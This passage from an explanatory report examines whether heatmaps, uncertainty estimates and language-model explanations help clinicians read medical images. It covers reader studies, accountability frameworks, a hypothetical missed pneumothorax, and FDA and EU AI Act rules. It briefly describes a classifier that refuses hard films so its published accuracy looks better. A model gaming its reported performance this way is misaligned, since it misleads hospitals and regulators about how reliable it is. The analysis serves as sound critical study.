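The advantage of marked regions was statistically significant when the advice was right, but the groups did not differ significantly when it was wrong. The wrong-advice comparison used only 429 readings, so its margin of error is at least 8 points either way, and one kind of explanation could still protect doctors noticeably better than the other. Taken at face value, the four figures imply that marked regions are better overall whenever the advice is right more than a quarter of the time.

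Accuracy differed much more between right and wrong advice than between explanations. Two of the eight films showed a pneumothorax. With right advice, physicians diagnosed these two films correctly in 297 of 313 readings (95%). When they were wrongly advised that the diagnosis was pneumonia, they did so in 26 of 115 (23%). The experiment had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many physicians would have found the pneumothorax on their own. The screen may also have encouraged agreement, because physicians could either accept a prewritten report or discard it and write their own.

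Marked regions also led physicians to agree with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on advice with marked regions, compared with 23 on advice with example cases. The researchers treat this speed as a sign that physicians relied on the advice without checking it, which saves time when the advice is right and is dangerous when it's wrong.

Three radiologists had drawn the boxes and chosen the examples, so the experiment tested ideal explanations. A real attention map might highlight the wrong lung or an empty corner of the film, and these results don't show how physicians would respond to that.

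The suggestions also came with a confidence between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with marked regions than with examples, but only if the displayed confidence was high. Radiologists did better with marked regions only if the displayed confidence was low. The displayed confidence had no detectable effect on how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they felt of their own diagnosis.

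We can learn little from these findings about real uncertainty estimates. The radiologists had drawn tighter boxes and picked more typical examples for high-confidence advice, so we can't separate the effect of the number from the effect of a better explanation. The researchers had also chosen the numbers at random, regardless of whether the advice was right, so physicians lost nothing by ignoring them.

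### Whether a heatmap exposes a biased model

Cinà and colleagues hope that a clinician who sees a heatmap highlight a chest tube will report the fault. A 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour tested a similar hope. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part, while AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants. They judged whether patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

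Some of the models were deliberately biased. One predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Half of the participants saw heatmaps with the predictions.

| Help from AI | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | (not applicable) |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
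| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps that pointed at the wrong part of the body could have alerted clinicians to the models' mistakes, but showing heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A clinician has to notice the highlight, realise what it implies about the model and then discount the advice. The experiment doesn't show where this process failed. Lack of knowledge may have contributed, since AuntMinnieEurope reports that two thirds of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Radiologists might do better with a highlighted drain, because they know a drain is a treatment, not a sign of disease. But until someone tests this, a hospital shouldn't count on doctors to discover the shortcut during ordinary work, even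 though legal duties of human oversight may depend on doctors catching such errors.

### Results across 51 studies

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image models. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, which score the importance of image regions or other features. Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the team rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

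| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 (33%) |

The results are best for usefulness, which depends largely on clinicians' opinions, and worst for safety, which hardly any studies measured. Clinicians' opinions can mislead. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs.

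The figure for diagnostic decisions is also too favourable to explanations, because it includes studies in which the improvement came from the AI's answer. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among its positive results, but the heatmaps added only 0.8 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed in response to the heatmaps, 31% changed to a wrong answer.

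Other careful studies of heatmaps were also discouraging. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists, which it left out of its main count because the explanations were designed by hand. Across 2,760 decisions, heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical descriptions of the findings.

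Ud Din and colleagues found more favourable results for example-based explanations, which show similar cases or altered versions of an image. In one study with 16 readers, seeing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, with ten readers, showing evidence for and against a diagnosis improved accuracy and brought trust closer to the model's reliability. The study with the strongest design found that counterfactual images led to better understanding and more trust than heatmaps did, but its 118 participants were not medical experts.

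The review suggests that examples work because doctors have to compare cases actively. Yet in the 220-physician experiment, examples did worse than marked regions when the advice was right. The kind of example may explain this, since a single typical image of the suggested diagnosis, unlike contrasting cases, gives a doctor no reason to consider an alternative.

Concept-based explanations describe a prediction in medical terms, such as anatomical landmarks. In the largest of six studies, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged such explanations of pregnancy ultrasound scans useful in about three quarters of cases. These ratings don't measure accuracy, but there is some evidence on accuracy from prostate MRI. Attribution maps did not help ten radiologists find lesions, while interactive concept-based explanations helped seven radiologists score them more accurately. Because the MRI studies had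 different designs and very few readers, their results justify a larger direct comparison but are not yet enough to choose a product.

### Showing doctors how uncertain the model is

Evaluations of systems that pass uncertain films to a radiologist usually assume that the radiologist will then decide as if there were no AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 physicians and 45 patients with respiratory failure. For each patient, a model gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers picked out 28 predictions, most of them wrong. One group of physicians saw these predictions, while another saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

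On those diagnoses, physicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the bad predictions and 64% when the system withheld them. Withholding recovered most of the lost accuracy, although each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. But compared with having no AI, physicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments, while raising fewer false alarms.

One possible reason is that physicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the model had found nothing. If so, the chest classifier could make radiologists less likely to diagnose a pneumothorax on the films it leaves to them. A clearer message might help, but only another experiment could confirm that. A real system would also be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold, because Jabbour and colleagues chose them knowing the right answers, while an uncertainty estimate would let confident errors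 through.

Other studies show participants the prediction with a confidence percentage. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave X-rays of arms and hands to 94 student and qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw a heatmap, and then saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

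| AI's diagnosis | Accuracy before AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap alone didn't help even when the AI was right, and it significantly lowered accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality. Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised accuracy when the diagnosis was right, but the confidence percentage appeared with it, so the experiment can't show what the percentage contributed. The percentage was sometimes badly misleading. On one examination, the AI missed an abnormality with 99.3% confidence. Participants' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale during the study, which was sensible because the AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations.

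*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports a breast cancer experiment that varied the AI confidence shown to clinicians. Low confidence made clinicians less likely to agree with the AI and slowed them slightly. High confidence did not significantly increase agreement, but performance dropped slightly. Caution at low confidence is useful if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence is low, but if the confidence scores are poorly calibrated, clinicians will reject good advice.

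Doctors may also misunderstand the certainty scale. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* displayed certainty as the distance from the decision threshold, so a value near 0% meant the model was close to undecided. According to the study, participants may have read it as a very low chance that the AI was right. On such a scale, the chest classifier would show 0% for a film that scored 0.5, even though its answer would have a 50% chance of being right.

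Explaining the uncertainty may help. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, train a network to reconstruct each input and treat the reconstruction error as a sign of uncertainty, giving more weight to the features that matter most to the prediction. The weighted errors show which features contribute to the uncertainty. In a study with medical experts, these explanations raised confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in incorrect ones, compared with uncertainty scores alone. This doesn't show whether the experts' own diagnoses improved.

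The most promising results come from conformal sets. In *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave cardiologists sets of possible diagnoses for heart traces, and the cardiologists' accuracy improved significantly. The gain was about half a standard deviation in complex cases and about two thirds of a standard deviation among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience. Adding written explanations improved accuracy further. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) had already found a benefit in a randomised trial with members of the general public.

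It isn't clear that these gains would carry over to the chest classifier. A heart trace can have many diagnoses, so a short list rules most of them out. For a yes/no question, a set that contains both answers rules out nothing and only marks the film as uncertain. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out more generally that theory doesn't settle how a person should best use a set. A doctor could treat it as a complete list or as a starting point, and would miss different diagnoses in each case.

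### Written reasons from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested written explanations on 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

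| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first answer) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses whose explanations were correct and those whose explanations were incorrect.)

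Only the step-by-step format produced a significant gain. The last column shows that radiologists who read the reasons followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, which gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasons helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The list was notably harmful, possibly because five named diagnoses looked like a complete set.

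Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasons. The advantage remained when the team adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasons brought no significant benefit. Limiting the analysis to those cases excluded many in which the advice could have made a difference, so it remains unclear whether the reasons themselves helped. Radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have revealed the danger of the list.

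Fluent explanations can also persuade people when the explanations are wrong. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that, in a skin disease experiment, AI made non-experts more accurate, largely because they deferred to it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that language-model explanations increased confidence even when the model was wrong, and that people often found vague explanations more convincing. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than non-experts and did best when they saw only the prediction. Explanations also increased reliance on the AI when users saw them before forming their own view.

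### A reader study for the chest classifier

A hospital could ask radiologists to record a diagnosis before they see the classifier's output, then randomly assign them to see the score alone, the score with a heatmap, or the score with a warning that the networks disagree. The first diagnosis gives an unaided baseline for each radiologist on the same film. Recording it may also reduce over-reliance on the classifier, so the hospital would have to keep this step in daily use for the results to apply.

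The wrong advice should be errors the classifier actually makes, such as a score of 0.03 for an untreated pneumothorax or 0.93 for a healthy lung with a drain. The heatmaps should also come from the classifier, because a study that used boxes drawn by a radiologist would not test the tool the hospital has.

The size of the study depends on how many readings with wrong advice it needs. Suppose that when radiologists see only the score, 25% of their readings are correct despite wrong advice, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35% with the heatmap. It needs about 330 readings with wrong advice in each group. If each radiologist reads 20 films, six of them with wrong advice, each group needs at least 55 radiologists, and more in practice because readings by the same person tend to be alike. Few hospitals have that many radiologists, so most would need to run the study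 with others.

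## What accountability requires of a medical imaging system

Reader studies measure how doctors decide on average, but when one decision harms a patient, someone has to explain that particular decision. A hospital has to prepare for this before it installs the classifier.

### The parts of accountability

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify its conduct, and a forum, which can be a person, an organisation or the public. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) breaks the relationship into steps. The actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor and passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, holds that accountability requires five elements: an actor, a forum,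 standards, a process and implications.

For the chest classifier, a hospital can turn this into five practical requirements:

| Part | What it could mean for the chest classifier |
|---|---|
| A responsible party | The manufacturer answers for the model, the hospital for how it set the model up, and the doctor for the reading |
| A record | The hospital can reconstruct what happened to one patient's film |
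| A standard | The classifier must detect a stated share of untreated cases, and a doctor must see what a competent colleague would see |
| A way to contest the decision | The patient can complain to a board that has the power to question all three parties |
| A remedy | The patient gets treatment and compensation, and someone corrects the fault |

The remedy goes further than Bovens's definition of accountability, in which the actor faces consequences. Fining the manufacturer would not help the patient or the next person with the same condition.

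The board also needs power over the parties. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* names three preconditions: the actor recognises the forum's authority, the forum can interrogate the actor, and the actor's power is limited. A hospital that buys a closed product without a contractual right to its version history and test results fails the second condition from the start.

The word "explain" has two meanings here. In Bovens's framework, an actor explains its own conduct, such as why a manufacturer released a model after testing it mostly on treated patients, whereas a heatmap is supposed to explain a model's output. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), supporters of the framework regard transparency and explainability as necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The necessary explanation is of what people did and why, and a manufacturer can give it without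 knowing why the model gave a particular film a score of 0.03.

### A missed pneumothorax

Suppose a hospital uses the chest classifier at night in its emergency department. Films that score 0.5 or more go straight to a radiologist, and the others wait until morning. At 2 a.m., a man who fell off a ladder has a chest X-ray that scores 0.03. All five networks in the ensemble give it similar scores. The emergency doctor sees the words "pneumothorax unlikely", the score, and a heatmap with a faint highlight near the top of the right lung. The doctor sends the man home. At 8 a.m., a radiologist sees the edge of a collapsed lung in that spot. By the time the hospital reaches the man, he is struggling to breathe and needs emergency treatment, and he later makes a complaint.

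An investigator could start by mixing the film with others and showing it to several emergency doctors who don't know the outcome. If nearly all of them see the lung's edge, the doctor on duty probably should have seen it too, unless something about the shift or the screen prevented it. If few see it, the case against the doctor is weak.

The investigator then turns to the classifier. Since a radiologist eventually reads every film, the hospital can compare a year of scores with the final diagnoses. Suppose it finds this among 10,000 films:

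| Pneumothorax cases | Number | Scored 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 200 | 196 (98%) |
| Without a chest drain | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The classifier detected 79% of all cases but only 40% of the untreated ones. A monthly report that listed treated and untreated cases separately might have revealed the difference before the man fell. *Designing Accountable Systems* notes that Bovens expects the actor to update the forum regularly, whereas Lindberg has the forum demand an account whenever it wants one. A hospital needs both, because by the time a patient complains, it is too late to help that patient.

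The score of 0.03 may still have been well calibrated. If 30 of the 1,000 films that scored close to 0.03 that year showed a pneumothorax, the scores matched the actual rate, and the man's film was one of the 30.

So the complaint depends partly on the threshold, which a person chose. Suppose 1,400 films scored between 0.02 and 0.5, including 54 of the 64 cases that the classifier missed. With a threshold of 0.02, a radiologist would have read about four more films a night and found one more pneumothorax for every 26 extra films. Whoever chose 0.5 has to justify not using the lower threshold. There may be a good reason, such as a single radiologist covering several hospitals, but it can't be found in an uncertainty estimate or heatmap.

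The investigator can also edit a realistic drain into the man's film. If that raises the score from 0.03 to 0.90 and adding other objects does not, the model is using the drain as a shortcut, and the manufacturer is accountable for it.

### What the investigator needs

| Evidence | Does an uncertainty log supply it? | Does a heatmap supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The original image | No | No |
| The model version | Only if the log records it with each score | No |
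| The output | Yes | No |
| The threshold, and who chose it | The value, if logged, but not the person or the reason | No |
| The local calibration record | The scores, but not the diagnoses or which patients had drains | No |
| What the doctor saw | The number, but not the screen | The picture, if the hospital saved it as displayed |
| What the doctor did | No | No |

The original image and the exact model version are especially valuable because an investigator can usually recreate the score and the heatmap with them. The investigator also needs the software that prepared the image and, for Monte Carlo dropout, the random numbers that determined which units were off. Without those numbers, the average will be similar to the one the doctor saw, but the spread will differ slightly.

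Investigators can easily lose track of which version of a classifier scored a film. In the US, a manufacturer can agree on a plan with the regulator in advance and then make the planned changes without a new submission (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The classifier an investigator tests in March may therefore differ from the one that scored the film in January.

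The hospital has to record the doctor's side of the case as it happens, because nobody can recreate it afterwards. The record has to include the screen's settings, such as whether the heatmap was on, when the doctor opened the image, what the doctor concluded, and whether the doctor reached that conclusion before or after the score appeared.

*Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that any record can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum, and that accountability rules generally call for information about an organisation's processes as well as its technical logs. The minutes of the meeting where 0.5 was chosen may therefore matter more to the complaint than the heatmap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) similarly builds on reviewability, a proposal that organisations record relevant information throughout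 the process, including the human parts.

### US rules

As of December 2026, none of the main US and EU texts on medical AI requires a heatmap or an uncertainty estimate for each patient. They do require or recommend other evidence, some of which is relevant to heatmaps and uncertainty estimates.

The first US text, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final guidance from January on which software the agency regulates. Software that advises doctors avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Another excludes any software that analyses a medical image, so the chest classifier would be a device even if a heatmap met the review criterion. The FDA's examples of devices include software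 that detects and highlights abnormalities in an image. A program that only turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report can fall outside the FDA's focus, but not if it also analyses the image to produce those findings.

The criterion on independent review still shows what the FDA thinks a doctor needs. The agency recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the validation results, including groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. For each patient, the software should also show relevant unknowns, such as missing or unexpected inputs. In one example, software that uses a patient's records to suggest follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because doctors cannot learn which information it used, whether its test data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced its recommendations.

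Two of the FDA's concerns apply to the emergency doctor at 2 a.m. The agency does not accept that doctors can independently review software meant for urgent decisions, because they are unlikely to have enough time. It also counts failing to act when no alert appeared as a form of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions.

In January 2025, the FDA published a second text, a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell an AI device (FDA, 2025). The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority list, for publication as resources permitted, and the agency does not appear to have issued it by December 2026. Even final guidance of this kind only makes recommendations to manufacturers, although the device laws behind it are binding.

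The draft comes closest to addressing uncertainty estimates and heatmaps directly. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how they chose thresholds and calibrated outputs, and that their public summaries describe the statistical confidence of predictions "as applicable". It considers information about output uncertainty important for its own reviewers, and suggests that some of it can come from studies of whether repeated measurements agree. Such agreement is not an uncertainty estimate for each patient, since a classifier can achieve it by giving the same wrong answer every time.

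The draft treats heatmaps as an optional feature that users may be able to switch on or off. Manufacturers who include heatmaps should explain them and test them with the intended users, because a badly designed visualisation "could also significantly mislead users". For software that helps doctors interpret images, the FDA treats reader studies as the usual main evidence of performance. It also recommends reporting results for separate groups, including by disease severity, hospital and equipment. Its list does not include the presence of a drain, but the draft warns about shortcuts.

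In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published voluntary principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", so a manufacturer can follow the principles even if nobody can describe the device's logic.

Legal duties still apply after a device goes on sale. The Congressional Research Service notes that adverse event reporting covers all devices, including the roughly 1,450 AI-enabled ones that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. It also describes an unresolved debate over whether the FDA needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. The missed pneumothorax example shows why some people want such powers, since a classifier can miss the condition in 60 untreated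 patients in a year without any one doctor noticing the pattern.

### EU rules

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component and falls under EU product safety law. The later date applies to AI in medical devices, which Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes as still high-risk. Until then, hospitals and manufacturers must follow the EU's existing device rules.

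Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require manufacturers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A manufacturer can describe a heatmap in these instructions, but Article 13 does not require it to build one or to provide a confidence level for each film.

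Article 14, on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools they might use but does not prescribe any. Because these people must actually be able to interpret the output, a heatmap that doctors misread would be poor evidence of compliance.

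Articles 12 and 26 matter more to the investigator. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A patient may well complain later than that, so a hospital should keep the logs for as long as patients can bring claims.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on AI. They can ask the organisation responsible what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. In the man's case, an honest answer would describe the score, the threshold and the doctor's reading; a heatmap alone would not be enough. But the right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and most diagnostic devices are high-risk under a different provision. The annex does include systems for emergency patient triage, so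 a lawyer could argue that it covers a classifier that sets the order in which radiologists read emergency films, though it is unclear whether the man's case would qualify. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the article depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a delay to the part of the Act that contains this definition, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

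The EU requirements could still change before 2028. The amendment allows the European Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where product laws already contain similar ones, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains. The Commission has also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

### What logged uncertainty makes possible

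Uncertainty estimates can support accountability because they allow rules that an auditor can check. If a hospital decides in advance to send every film with a score between 0.02 and 0.5 to a radiologist, an auditor can use the log to see whether it did so and how often the model was wrong on the remaining films. Mena and colleagues argue on similar grounds that adding an uncertainty estimate makes a closed model auditable for the risk of inaccurate decisions. Their claim is reasonable, but much narrower than a claim that the model is accountable. They start from five principles for accountable algorithms (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness) and address only accuracy and auditability.

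Bektaş and Gönen define an accountable model as one that developers have evaluated thoroughly, whose limitations and uncertainties are documented, and whose use avoids unjust harm. This documentation would help the investigator. But the definition doesn't require a forum, so a manufacturer that nobody has the power to question could still produce it all.

A deferral rule can also make a classifier look better than it is. The FDA warns about this in its draft, using quality-control software that rejects poor images, some of which may really be good images of difficult cases. Suppose two classifiers each receive 1,000 films:

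| Classifier | Films answered | Correct answers | Accuracy on answered films | Accuracy if every refusal counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 855 | 95.0% | 85.5% |
| B | 980 | 900 | 91.8% | 90.0% |

Classifier A looks better only because it refuses more films. The last column is the kind of worst-case check that the FDA recommends. This check is strict for a hospital with radiologists ready to read the refused films, but it stops a manufacturer from improving its published accuracy by refusing hard cases.

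In the man's case, the log would show that the hospital followed its rule and that the rule did not protect him. Deferring films on which the five networks disagreed would not have helped either, because they agreed on his. The log is therefore useful evidence against the rule and in favour of the doctor, who received no warning. If a software update introduced the fault, the hospital can also use the log to find every patient whose film that version scored and have someone read those films again.

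### How an untested heatmap can shift blame

Suppose the manufacturer responds to the complaint by saying that its heatmap highlighted the top of the right lung, so the doctor was warned. If the heatmap had highlighted the left lung, the manufacturer could have said that the doctor should have noticed that the classifier was unreliable. When nobody has tested what a heatmap shows or what doctors can do with it, the manufacturer can use either result to blame the doctor.

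The first reply is particularly weak here. A highlight on a negative film can mark evidence against the disease, so the doctor could reasonably have taken the faint colour as reassurance.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* similarly suggests that explanations can give patients a false impression of controlling the system, and that designers may then escape some of the responsibility. The argument is theoretical, but it applies at least as strongly to doctors, who have the authority to overrule the classifier. The experiments on over-reliance add to the concern, since heatmaps that exposed a biased model did little to help clinicians resist its advice.

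Doctors are still responsible for looking at the film, and a heatmap does not excuse missing an obvious lung edge. A heatmap could also legitimately raise what a hospital expects of doctors, as other diagnostic tools have, but only if it has passed tests of faithfulness and helped doctors in a reader study.

Regulators partly support this view. The FDA states in its draft that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. Under that principle, a manufacturer that knew its classifier missed 60% of untreated cases could not meet its duty just by disclosing this in the manual and displaying a heatmap. In the EU, Article 14 will require the manufacturer to make oversight possible, and Article 26 will require the hospital to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

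Before using the classifier, a hospital can prevent much of the argument by writing down what it expects the doctor to do with each item on the screen and which test shows that doctors can do this in the time they have. If no test supports the heatmap, the hospital can leave it off the doctor's screen and let developers and auditors use it to look for shortcuts. If it displays the heatmap anyway, it should state in the same document that nobody will treat it as a warning the doctor ignored.
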